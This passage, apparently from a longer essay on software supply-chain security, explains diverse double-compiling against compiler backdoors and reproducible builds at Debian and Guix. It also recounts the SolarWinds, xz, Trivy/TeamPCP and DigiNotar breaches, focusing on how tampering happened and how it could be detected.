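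The other bug was in how tcc stored certain decimal numbers. They took up ten bytes in a twelve-byte space, and tcc never set the remaining two, so whatever was already in memory there ended up in the executable. Once he had worked around both bugs, the files matched. He then used the verified version to establish what the original, unmodified tcc's executable should be.

This showed that the procedure could work on a real compiler. It was weaker evidence that tcc was clean, because he had also used GCC to build the first tcc executable in the chain. A backdoor in GCC aimed at tcc could have compromised both the compiler under test and the test.

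A member of his dissertation committee asked him to try the method on a malicious compiler. He used two small compilers for the language Lisp that the researcher Wolfgang Goerigk had written to study the trusting-trust attack. One was correct and the other carried a self-reproducing backdoor. Both translated a factorial program identically, and each could reproduce itself from the clean source code. But when they translated a small login program, the output of one version identified it as the correct login, and the output of the other identified it as the incorrect one.

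With an unrelated Lisp system as the second compiler, stage2 was identical to the correct compiler and different from the infected one. A listing of the differences immediately showed code that looked for the login program, which a legitimate compiler would have no reason to include. This result is the most direct evidence that the test detects backdoored compilers, although the compiler was tiny and its backdoor was not disguised.

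GCC was a much harder test. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the GCC executables that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but failed because the Fedora project had not kept enough information about how it built them. Wheeler then built his own executable of an old version, GCC 3.0.4, and used an Intel compiler as cT. He chose the old version partly because Intel's compiler could not easily translate the three newer ones he tried.

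Again the files did not match at first. GCC stored the name of the folder in which he had built it, so he had to use the same folder name in the test. A more obscure problem was in GCC's build process. According to the manual, it rebuilt everything with the newly built compiler, but it actually reused one library from the previous round, so the finished executable contained code generated by two compilers. He corrected the process, repeated both builds, and got identical files.

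The match covered GCC's C compiler but not the assembler, the linker or the operating system, which Wheeler assumed to be sound. A backdoor in one of those could have affected both builds equally. Even so, the result showed that the method can work on a large compiler. Every unexpected difference in the tcc and GCC tests had an innocent explanation, but finding it took long and tedious investigation. After several false alarms, a tester may be tempted to dismiss a mismatch caused by a real backdoor.

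The method has since been used in practice on at least one compiler outside Wheeler's own work. GNU Mes includes a small C compiler that serves as a starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system from source code. People working on Mes built this compiler on three Linux systems, Guix, Nix and Debian, with three major versions of GCC and later with tcc. Every build produced the same file, bit for bit. Wheeler welcomes this but notes that the builds are less independent than they look, because the three GCC versions are closely related and the three systems share many components. He also mentions a 2023 master's thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz at KTH in Sweden, which carried out a trusting-trust attack in a hypothetical Bitcoin theft and used diverse double-compiling as the defence.

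### Does the test only move trust to the second compiler?

One objection, based on Thompson's moral, is that the tester did not create cT herself either. She now seems to have to trust cT instead of cA, and she can't inspect cT any better.

This would be a good objection if she threw cA away and used cT for everything. She would then depend entirely on cT, and might even have replaced a clean compiler with an infected one. Some earlier proposals had a related weakness. Wheeler's 2006 slides for a talk also called *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describe a suggestion that users recompile their compilers with a second compiler or from reworded source code. Each concerned user would have to do this separately, and their work would not give anyone else more confidence.

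Diverse double-compiling uses cT to check cA, so an attacker can deceive the tester only by corrupting both compilers in such a way that they produce exactly the same bytes. He must usually do this without knowing which compiler the tester will use as cT, since she can choose it after he has planted his backdoor. She can choose one that is older than cA, because its makers could hardly have prepared a backdoor for a program that did not yet exist, but she must be sure that her copy is really that old. She can also write cT herself and keep it secret. It can be slow and have few features, because it only has to compile one program correctly.

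She can also repeat the test with other compilers. As an invented example, suppose nine other compilers could do the job and an attacker has planted matching backdoors in three of them. If she picks one at random, the chance that the test misses the backdoor is one in three. If she picks two different ones, the test misses it only if both are corrupted, and the chance falls to one in 12. With three, it is one in 84.

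In practice, a tester may have fewer than nine compilers to choose from. Intel's compiler could not translate the newer versions of GCC, and most of the Mes builds used some version of GCC. According to the same slides, someone who controlled two or three compilers would control almost every computer in the world. An ambitious attacker would therefore start with the popular compilers, which a tester is also likely to try first. An obscure compiler is less likely to be compromised, but it is also less likely to be able to compile the source code. Compiler developers can help by writing their source code in a plain, standard form of the language that many other compilers can translate.

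A well-known experiment also seems to count against the method. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had several programmers write the same program independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replies that they were studying accidental errors over a million different inputs. His test has only one input that matters, the source code of the compiler and its parent, and he is looking for a self-reproducing backdoor, which two teams will not write by accident. His reply rules out coincidence, but not a single attacker who has gained access to both teams. To guard against such an attacker, the tester has to rely on her choice of compilers.

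The tester still has to trust that nobody has corrupted all the compilers she used to exactly the same effect, but this is much more plausible than her earlier assumption that one particular compiler was clean. Wheeler compares passing the test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, because the tester can always add evidence but can rarely exclude every possibility. The comparison is apt, although the formal proof in the same dissertation may lead a hasty reader to expect more. That proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, and the tester has to supply her own grounds for believing them.

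### What a match proves

If these assumptions hold, a match proves that the executable corresponds to its source code. Wheeler takes this to mean that the executable does exactly what the source code specifies.

The test does not prove that the source code is harmless or that the compiler is free of bugs. If someone has written a backdoor into sA in plain view, an uncompromised compiler will include it in cA, and the files will match. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting calls into the programs it compiled to report on their use. The test would not normally detect this, because the manufacturer had put it there.

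Somebody therefore still has to read the source code, and a skilled attacker can write harmful code that looks innocent. Programmers have held contests in writing such code. But programmers routinely read source code, and after a match, a reviewer who finds the source code clean has good reason to think the executable is clean too.

The result applies only to the executable that the tester examined. Another file with the same name and version number may be infected, so she should publish the hashes of the executable and the source code with her result. Wheeler suggests that government agencies or other well-regarded organisations could test important compilers and publish the hashes. A user who can't run the test herself would then only have to compare the hash of her copy with the published one. She would be trusting the organisation, but if the source code is public, anyone who doubts the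 result can repeat the test with a compiler of their choice.

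## Reproducible builds and bootstrapping from a small seed

Diverse double-compiling tests compilers, but most software on a computer isn't a compiler, and most people install it as ready-made executables. To check whether an executable came from its published source code, someone can rebuild it from that source and compare the two files. The comparison is only useful if honest builds of the same source always produce identical files.

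A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the finished files. This definition comes from *Definitions*, a page by the Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates much of the work in this area. The build environment usually includes the compiler and library versions and any settings that affect the result.

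An outsider also has to find out what those versions and settings were. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) therefore calls a published file "verifiable" only if someone who has only that file can recover enough about its source code and build environment to make an equivalent copy. Wheeler lacked this information for Fedora's GCC. Debian, a large volunteer-run version of Linux, now keeps a "buildinfo" file for each package, recording the environment its own machines used to build it.

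### Why honest builds differ

Levsen (2026), who has worked on reproducible builds at Debian since 2014, listed the common causes of mismatches in the talk *reproduce.debian.net*. He wrote "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice, and "all the rest" once.

Timestamps get into executables in several ways. In C, the compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the current date, so a program that uses it to display its build date will differ if it is compiled on another day. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of builds for security-critical software, also mentions archives, which bundle files together and record each file's owner and when it last changed. Developers can delete the dates or overwrite them with fixed values. Many build tools also accept a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives them a fixed date to use instead of the current one, usually the date of the last change to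 the source code.

File order is a less obvious cause. When a build tool lists the files in a folder, their order can depend on the disk. If the tool joins the pieces of a program in that order, two machines may produce the same pieces in different places. Sorting the names first prevents this. Developers can look for the fault with disorderfs, which deliberately makes the file system behave inconsistently.

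The build path, the name of the folder where a program is built, caused one of Wheeler's mismatches. He used the same folder name for each build, but developers can instead tell the compiler to store a fixed name in place of the real one.

None of these differences changes what the program does in any important way, but GNU's *Reproducible Builds* points out that confirming this can be hard work. The diffoscope tool helps by unpacking both files and showing where they differ. It is still much better to remove the harmless differences in advance, because an attacker's change is easy to overlook among hundreds of mismatched dates.

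### Rebuilders, and what to do when one disagrees

A rebuilder is a person or organisation that repeats other people's builds and publishes the results. Debian's rebuilders use a program called rebuilderd. For each package Debian distributes, it recreates the environment described in the buildinfo file, builds the package again and compares the two copies. Levsen counted five or six such installations for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He runs Debian's main one and asked his audience to set up more so that they would not have to put all their trust in him.

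Suppose Debian publishes a package whose hash begins with 7c1e, and a university, a company and a hobbyist each rebuild it. The university and the company get 7c1e, but the hobbyist gets e940. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the open-source security group OpenSSF, says that several rebuilders can reach a consensus on the "correct" result and treat any deviation as suspect. By that rule the package passes. The hobbyist has probably made a simple mistake, such as using the wrong version of a library.

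The majority could still be wrong. If Debian, the university and the company all used the same backdoored compiler and the hobbyist had a clean one, hers would be the only good copy, so somebody should look at the differences before dismissing her result. It would be more worrying if all three rebuilders got e940 and only Debian had 7c1e, because something would then most likely have gone wrong on Debian's machine.

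A user who can't investigate can set a rule in advance, such as installing only packages that at least two of the three rebuilders have matched. An attacker who alters Debian's copy must then also corrupt two rebuilders. Requiring all three to match is stricter, but lets one careless or malicious rebuilder block an urgent security fix.

### How much of Debian can be rebuilt

Levsen gave these results on 9 May 2026. Trixie is Debian's current stable version, and forky is the next one, still in preparation.

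| Version | Packages | Rebuilt identically | Source packages with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| forky | The same for all processors | 98.3% | 419 |
| forky | Compiled for 64-bit PCs | 97.2% | 512 |
| trixie | The same for all processors | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| trixie | Compiled for 64-bit PCs | 95.6% | 803 |

For these figures, the rebuilders imitated Debian's own build process as closely as they could. A separate stress test varies the build conditions, and it gave lower figures for forky on 64-bit PCs. In June 2026 Reproducible Builds reported that 95.4% of packages were reproducible in that test, 3.3% gave different results and 0.9% failed to build. Some developers consider the imitation test too easy, but only that test checks whether anyone can reproduce the files users actually install.

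The packages that still fail mostly have the familiar faults. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) lists three newly catalogued problems in Debian: a tool that writes the build date into release notes, a font program whose output depends on the time zone, and packages that contain log files. In some other packages, the only visible difference between builds is in the build ID, a code that identifies the build. The underlying difference is probably in debugging information, which Debian moves to a separate file that the automatic comparison does not cover.

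Levsen added to his list of causes that "somewhere in there there might be backdoors". He showed the output of a small program that checks a user's own computer. It found that 60 of the 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible. A backdoor in one of those 60 would be enough to compromise the machine, but anyone looking for a package altered during the build can start with 60 packages instead of 2,268.

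In May, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The software that admits packages to the next version now blocks new packages that are not reproducible and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible. Existing packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now, and Gevers said in a follow-up message that maintainers could ask for exceptions. Levsen regards reaching 100% reproducibility as a political decision, since Debian could refuse the remaining packages.

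Other collections are much further behind. The July report from Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Jens Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The researchers' own program, which ignores differences it classifies as harmless, accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used equivalent source code. These higher figures are useful, but relying on them means trusting the rules that decide which differences are harmless, whereas comparing hashes requires no such rules.

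Rebuilding also gets harder with time. The same report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, an app store for open-source software, had once confirmed as reproducible. The researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical. Most of the others failed because a component the build needed had disappeared. A user may therefore be unable to check an old program even if its developers did everything right at the time.

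### Building a system from 357 bytes

To get the same bytes as Debian, the rebuilders have to use the same compiler. If that compiler carried a backdoor like Thompson's, they would all produce the same infected executable, and their hashes would match. Diverse double-compiling could expose the backdoor. Another approach is to stop relying on any ready-made compiler.

A system that builds all its software from source code still needs some executables to begin with. According to the manual for Guix, a version of Linux from the GNU project, these usually add up to about 250 MB, and auditing them is "next to impossible". Bootstrapping means starting from a much smaller executable, called a seed, and using it to build a slightly better tool, which builds a better one, and so on up to a modern compiler. In April 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced a collection of more than 22,000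 packages built from a seed of 357 bytes.

The seed is a version of hex0, a program that reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a file, skips any comments, and writes the byte that each pair stands for. One line of its source code, for example, consists of the digits 58 and a comment explaining that this instruction fetches the number of arguments. Hex0 can build itself, as the C compiler could in Thompson's attack, but it has no comparable place to hide a backdoor. Every byte of the executable should appear in the source code as two digits, so a patient reader with the processor's manual can check all 357 bytes.

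Hex0 builds hex1 and hex2, more convenient versions of the same tool, and these lead through several simple translators to M2-Planet, a compiler for a subset of C. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, which is about 5,000 lines of simple C and can run a fuller C compiler written in the language Scheme. That compiler builds a modified version of tcc, the small compiler on which Wheeler first tried his method. With tcc, Guix can build GCC 2.95.3, a very old version, and work up to newer ones.

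The bootstrap has to go through old versions because newer ones need more tools to build. GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and the GNU C Library, which nearly every Linux program uses, has required Python since 2018. The Guix developers note that people solved much of the bootstrapping problem for GNU software in the early 1990s but later forgot how.

*The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023), a news item on the Linux site LWN, rightly includes "almost" in its headline. The early build steps ran under the control of a prebuilt helper program, Guile, whose executable was about 25 MB, some 70,000 times the size of the seed. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also had to be running already. A corrupted kernel or processor could alter any of the tools as it loaded them. Some software was not built from the seed at all, including the compiler for the language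 Haskell, on which many packages depended.

These gaps are serious but would be awkward to exploit. To plant a compiler backdoor through the kernel or the helper program, an attacker would have to anticipate this unusual chain of tools and tamper with one without breaking the next. People could also run the chain on machines with different kernels and processors and compare the results.

If anything, bootstrapping adds to the source code that somebody has to read, because a backdoor in the source of any tool in the chain could pass into everything built later, as in Wheeler's "pop-up" attack. Few people will ever read all of GCC 2.95.3, but its source code is at least readable, whereas the 250 MB of executables was not.

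### SolarWinds: a file swapped during the build

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. In December 2020 it emerged that intruders had been adding a backdoor to Orion on the company's build server. *SUNSPOT*, a report by CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that investigated, explains how they did it.

The intruders installed a program that checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, the program saved a copy of one source file, replaced it with a backdoored version before the compiler read it, and restored the original when the build finished, so developers who opened the file at any other time saw only their own code. The program also compared hashes to confirm that it was replacing the intended version of the file, since a failed build would have prompted someone to investigate. The added code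 suppressed compiler warnings about itself.

According to Krebs on Security (2021), an October 2019 update already contained the attackers' test code, and by February 2020 they were inserting the real backdoor. SolarWinds digitally signed the infected versions and sent them out as normal updates. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid, because the files came from SolarWinds. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers were interested in only a few hundred of the customers who received the backdoor, and then sent those customers further malware.

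A second build on a clean machine would have used the original source file and produced an executable without the backdoor. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, cites SolarWinds as evidence that independent rebuilding has a real benefit. Comparing the two executables could have exposed the tampering, provided that Orion's build was reproducible and the intruders could not reach the second machine. They might have been able to reach a spare server on the same network.

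Customers could not have rebuilt Orion to check it, because its source code was not public. SolarWinds would have had to do the rebuild for them or give an outsider access to the code. If the intruders had known about such a check, they could have put the backdoor in the company's permanent copy of the source code instead. The original build and the rebuild would then both have contained it, but the company's developers would have had a chance to see it.

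### xz: a backdoor in the release files

The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, was in files that distributors had good reason to treat as source code. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) reports that a maintainer using the name Jia Tan covertly introduced the backdoor over three years. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two infected releases, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, to late February and 9 March 2024.

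Open-source projects usually keep their source code in a public repository, which records every change, and publish each release as a compressed bundle that often includes build scripts missing from the repository. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that the line that triggered the xz backdoor was only in the bundles. Most of the malicious code was also in the repository, disguised as compressed test files. During a build, the build script extracted this code and added it to xz's library. On Debian and several other systems, the program that accepts remote logins loads that library indirectly, and Malka says the backdoor let an attacker run commands on those machines.

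Rebuilding would not have exposed the xz backdoor. A rebuilder who started from the same bundle and recreated Debian's conditions would have produced the same backdoored library and confirmed Debian's hash. The backdoor was added only when xz was built as part of making a Debian or RPM package, so a programmer who compiled it on her own might well have got a clean copy. Freund thought this restriction was probably meant to hinder investigators.

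In *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025), Malka proposes building the program a second time from independently obtained source files and checking whether the results are identical. Distributors could avoid the release bundles by always building from the repository, but xz is one of the tools they need at an early stage. In *A smaller, more trustable tarball*, a reader's comment on LWN, farnz (2025) explains that building xz from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, whose own package requires xz. Malka avoids this circular dependency by making the comparison later, once the basic tools exist.

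His check could have exposed the line that was missing from the repository, but only in a build where the backdoor was active. It would also have failed if the attacker had put the line in the repository. That would have been riskier for the attacker because other people read the changes there, although nobody had objected to the test files.

A study of 2,984 Python packages, included in the July report from Reproducible Builds, suggests that comparing each bundle with the repository instead of doing a second build would produce many false alarms. Releases often contain added or altered files for ordinary reasons, and for about 15% of the packages the researchers could not rely on version labels to find the right point in the repository's history.

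Andres Freund, a developer of the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were taking a lot of processor time on Debian's development version. In the example he published, a refused login took 0.807 seconds with the infected library and 0.299 seconds without it. He had also seen errors from valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz itself and announced it on 29 March 2024. Most of the Linux distributions that had adopted the infected versions had put them only in pre-release editions.

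The attacker had already tried to hide some of these clues. Version 5.6.1 included changes meant to stop the valgrind errors and removed names from the malicious code, the kind of clue that had exposed Thompson's compiler at PWB. The delay remained because the backdoor searched long lists of functions every time the login program started. Malka attributes the discovery to Freund's diligence "(and maybe luck)".

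## The Trivy scanner compromise of March 2026

Trivy is an open-source vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. Most software contains components that other people wrote, and researchers regularly find security flaws in them. Trivy identifies the components in a piece of software, checks them against databases of known flaws, and reports the ones that need attention. In March 2026 attackers used Trivy to steal passwords and keys from the organisations that ran it.

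### How a scanner came to be near the keys

Software teams usually run Trivy in a build pipeline, a series of steps that a server carries out automatically whenever a programmer submits a change. A typical pipeline fetches the source code, compiles it, tests it, scans it and publishes the result. People may look at the scan report only when it lists a problem. *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon* (Hartman and Johnson, 2026) reports that thousands of pipelines were routinely running Trivy on the day of the main attack.

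A pipeline needs secrets, such as a key to the company's cloud account or a password for publishing new versions. The scan needs very few of them, since Trivy mainly reads the software and the list of known flaws. But a pipeline's steps often run on the same machine, where malicious code in one step may be able to reach secrets meant for another.

Many of these pipelines run on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share source code. Programmers can add ready-made steps, called actions, to a pipeline. Aqua publishes the actions trivy-action, which runs a scan, and setup-trivy, which installs the scanner. A team adds a scan by writing a line that names the action and a version, and GitHub fetches the action's code each time the pipeline runs.

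### From the first theft to 19 March

The attackers first gained access in late February, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). They exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and stole a privileged access token, a credential that let them act on the project's behalf. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials.

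The maintainers replaced their credentials but did not cancel all the old ones at once, according to their GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). The process took a few days, during which an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new secrets. The advisory presents this only as a possibility, but Aqua states that the attackers kept some access through credentials that were still valid.

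At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags and all seven of setup-trivy's to malicious code. They also triggered Trivy's automatic release process, which built a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4, and published it through the project's usual channels.

The attackers added the malicious code in 0.69.4 during the build, as at SolarWinds, so people who compiled Trivy from its main source code got a clean program. An independent rebuild could have exposed the difference, but the rebuilder would have had only about three hours before the maintainers withdrew the release. Signatures were little help, because they come from Trivy's release process, which the attackers had been able to run. The advisory's list of malicious files includes a signature for 0.69.4, and its instructions for verifying an older version include checking that the signature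 predates the attack.

Aqua says that the Trivy team "identified and contained" the attack at about 20:38. The attack does not seem to have been fully contained by then, since the advisory lists malicious trivy-action tags as in place until 05:40 the next morning. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, the attackers also deleted the original discussion disclosing the attack and flooded its replacements with spam. On 22 March they used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software. They also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

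### Movable tags and fixed hashes

GitHub stores each saved state of a project's source code as a commit and identifies it by a hash, which depends on the commit's contents and history. Hashes are awkward to read, so developers also attach tags such as "0.34.0" to commits. Anyone with sufficient access to the project can move a tag to another commit.

Suppose a team had reviewed version 0.34.0 of trivy-action and set its pipeline to use that tag. On the morning of 19 March, the pipeline would have fetched the reviewed code from GitHub, but that evening the unchanged pipeline would have fetched the attackers' code. Staying on an old version was no protection, because the attackers had moved nearly all the old tags too.

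The attackers also copied the original author's name, the dates and the description onto each forged commit. Aqua later found that the forged commits lacked the GitHub signature that the originals had carried, and that a commit dated 2021 directly followed one made in March 2026. An investigator could spot these signs of forgery, but hardly any team would check a tag's history before every scan.

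If the team had given the commit's hash instead of the tag, a practice called pinning, GitHub would have supplied the reviewed code or nothing. Attackers who could move the tag still could not feasibly write different code with the same hash. According to the advisory, the attack did not affect users who had pinned trivy-action to a safe commit made after 9 April 2025.

The date matters because earlier versions of trivy-action fetched setup-trivy by its tag. A team that had pinned one of these versions got a safe trivy-action, which could then fetch a malicious setup-trivy. Users who had set the action to install the latest scanner were also exposed while 0.69.4 was available. A hash fixes only the code it was computed from, and that code may fetch something else. A team that pinned trivy-action for the first time that evening could have pinned the malicious version. Someone also has to update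 a pinned hash to get security fixes, which is probably one reason so many teams used tags.

The attackers left only tag 0.35.0 alone. The maintainers credit a GitHub feature that locks releases against changes, which they had switched on in early March. Aqua gives that explanation in one passage, but in another it says the attackers had built their forgeries on the commit that 0.35.0 already pointed to, so moving the tag would have been awkward and conspicuous. Both may be true. Aqua also reports that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious tags, possibly because the attackers had locked them after moving them. The maintainers then could not reuse the old names for the restored versions, so they added a "v" in front. The badge was poor evidence of safety, since someone could have moved the tag before locking it.

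### The spread to Checkmarx and LiteLLM

The stolen credentials gave attackers access to other projects, including one at Checkmarx, another security company. Its products include KICS, which scans the files that describe a company's cloud systems for insecure settings. Checkmarx (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy and says that attackers gained access to its GitHub repositories on 19 March. Four days later they published malicious versions of several of its tools.

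The attackers used the same tag trick on two Checkmarx actions. Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* reports that they moved 35 tags of the KICS action, and that Checkmarx took the action down shortly after a user reported the problem. Hartman (2026) found in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that they compromised all 91 tags of the second action. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) likewise lists every release of both actions before the repaired ones as affected.

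Checkmarx also had trouble shutting the attackers out. On 22 April they used cached credentials to publish a second batch of malicious tools, and on 9 May a malicious Checkmarx plugin appeared for Jenkins, a program that runs build pipelines. The company believes the attackers again used access from the March break-in.

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use more than 100 AI models through one connection. Its developers ran Trivy in their pipeline as a security check. On 24 March, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The developers believe the compromise began with Trivy and that the attacker may have used a maintainer's PyPI account (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). Schaumann (2026) also writes "apparently" when linking the compromise to Trivy in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a message to a security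 mailing list.

The attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, so LiteLLM's source code on GitHub was unaffected. Users who installed from that source were not exposed, nor were those who ran the official Docker image, which specifies exact versions of its components. Others may have received the malicious package without installing LiteLLM themselves, because another tool they installed, such as a framework for building AI agents, depended on LiteLLM and accepted its newest version.

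| What the attackers altered | Malicious from (UTC) | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action, 76 of 77 tags | 19 March, 17:43 | 12 hours |
| setup-trivy, all 7 tags | 19 March, 17:43 | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 3 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22 March, 15:43 | 10 hours |
| KICS action, 35 tags | 23 March, 12:58 | 4 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | 40 minutes |

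A team that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided the malicious versions of Trivy and LiteLLM in the table. Waiting would not have protected it from the moved tags, which looked like old releases. Waiting also delays security fixes, so it isn't obviously a good rule for all software.

### Confirmed harm and claimed harm

The best-documented victim is the European Commission. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers got in through Trivy. The Commission had received a compromised version through its normal software updates, and on 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of its cloud accounts. They copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data from the system that hosts the europa.eu websites. The data relates to as many as 71 of its clients, 42 within the Commission and at least 29 in other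 EU bodies.

CERT-EU confirmed that the data included names, usernames and email addresses. It also found at least 51,992 files related to outgoing emails, most of them automatic notifications with little or no content. The attackers did not alter any website or take one offline. CERT-EU had found no sign that they moved into the Commission's other cloud accounts, although the stolen key could have let them do so. ShinyHunters, the extortion group that published the data on 28 March, claimed that it also had confidential documents and contracts. CERT-EU was still analysing the databases when it reported and had neither confirmed nor ruled this out.

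The Australian Federal Police estimate that the whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and that the attackers stole over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 GB of data, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). The police put the worldwide cost of repairs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These totals cover attacks on many tools over several months, and nobody has published an official figure for Trivy's share.

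The two men, aged 21 and 23, were arrested in Western Australia on 26 August and face 14 charges between them. Police allege that they belonged to TeamPCP, the group whose name appeared in the malicious code. Aqua notes that the name could have been planted to mislead, but considers the attribution plausible because the code resembled the group's earlier tools.

Other numbers have less support. KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) reports TeamPCP's claim that it compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's own code repositories in May. It also cites a security firm's finding that the LiteLLM attack alone took secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. The police estimate is a minimum, so the firm's figure does not strictly contradict it, but the two should not be added together. TeamPCP also claimed a partnership with a ransomware group called Vect, but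 Trend Micro (2026) could not verify this. Vect did start naming victims in April, with data that Trend Micro says was attributed to credentials TeamPCP had stolen.

Many Trivy users probably lost nothing. Of the 767 public repositories counted in the daily.dev summary, 45 had definitely run the malicious code and five had directly exposed secrets of their own. Public repositories may not be typical of company pipelines, which often hold more valuable keys.

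### Why attackers would choose a scanner

Trivy was a good target because it ran automatically in many organisations, often with access to keys unrelated to scanning. The attackers could compromise one scanner to collect keys from all of these organisations at once, then use some of those keys to corrupt the next tool. They did not have to persuade victims to install anything unusual. Organisations that scanned every build were more exposed to this attack than those that never scanned, but that is not a good reason to stop scanning.

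A better answer is to give the scanner less access. CERT-EU recommends limiting a pipeline's credentials to the permissions it needs and watching for unexpected connections. A team could go further and run the scan on a separate machine that holds no publishing passwords or cloud keys. Malicious code there might still steal the source code being scanned or leave a flaw out of the report, but it could not steal passwords or keys that were never on the machine. This separation protects them even if nobody has noticed that the scanner is compromised.

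### The scans still worked

The attackers altered the Trivy action so that roughly the first half of a 204-line script stole credentials, while the second half still ran the genuine scan. Users therefore got the report they expected and, as Aqua points out, might have noticed nothing wrong.

A buyer could catch the backdoored invoice checker described earlier by happening to test the right invoice. But even a perfect set of test cases would not have exposed the altered action, because accurate results were evidence only that the scanning code worked. The scanner could find every flaw it was supposed to find and still steal the keys.

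People could detect the theft only by checking something other than the scan results, such as the hash of the action's code or the machine's network connections. The European Commission's security staff received their first alerts on 24 March, five days after the attackers obtained the key, when monitoring picked up unusual activity in the cloud account and a jump in network traffic.

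## The DigiNotar breach of 2011

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Unlike the people who altered Trivy, who wanted the keys stored near it, this intruder wanted DigiNotar's own signature, which browsers worldwide accepted. Someone then used a false certificate with that signature to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, while the victims' browsers showed a secure connection.

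*Black Tulip*, by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), is the fullest account of the breach. They worked for Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm. DigiNotar called in Fox-IT on 30 August 2011, and the firm soon worked for the Dutch interior ministry as well. DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. By 2011 it issued ordinary website certificates, certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for the Dutch government's online services.

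### From a web server to the signing keys

DigiNotar kept its signing servers in a room behind several electronic doors, a hand scanner and a PIN check, but its network was much easier to enter. According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the public web servers ran outdated software, and a single login with a weak password gave access to every signing server. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software.

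| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the secure network, which contains the signing servers |
| 10 July | After a week of failed attempts, the intruder issues the first false certificates, 283 in one day |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and starts revoking them |
| 20 July | The last known false certificates appear |
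| 4 August | Large-scale interception begins in Iran |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a public forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the false Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The intruder could get false certificates signed without stealing DigiNotar's private keys. The keys were in a separate device that never released them unencrypted, and an employee had to activate them with a smartcard and PIN. But some keys were always active so that the servers could automatically sign lists of revoked certificates. Anyone who controlled those servers could also use the device to sign false certificates.

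DigiNotar noticed the breach through a routine automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its back-office records. The test had been out of order, and when it was working again, on 19 July, it flagged certificates that had no matching records. A working test would presumably have caught the first ones within a day or so of 10 July. By 27 July DigiNotar had revoked 332 certificates, but not the one that the attacker went on to use against Google's users.

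### Reading mail over a secure connection

Suppose a woman in Tehran opened Gmail in Firefox in mid-August. Her computer looked up the numerical address of Google's server by asking a name server, a directory that her internet provider would normally run. Name servers store recent answers to save time, and the attacker had probably planted a forged answer among them. Her browser therefore connected to the attacker's machine.

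That machine sent the browser the false certificate. Its name, `*.google.com`, covered every Google service at an address ending in google.com. The certificate passed the usual checks because its name and dates were right and DigiNotar was in the browser's root store. The browser then queried DigiNotar's status server to check whether the certificate had been revoked, and the server returned "good". The attacker's machine could also prove that it held the matching private key, because the certificate contained the attacker's public key, not Google's. So the browser set up an encrypted connection and marked it as secure.

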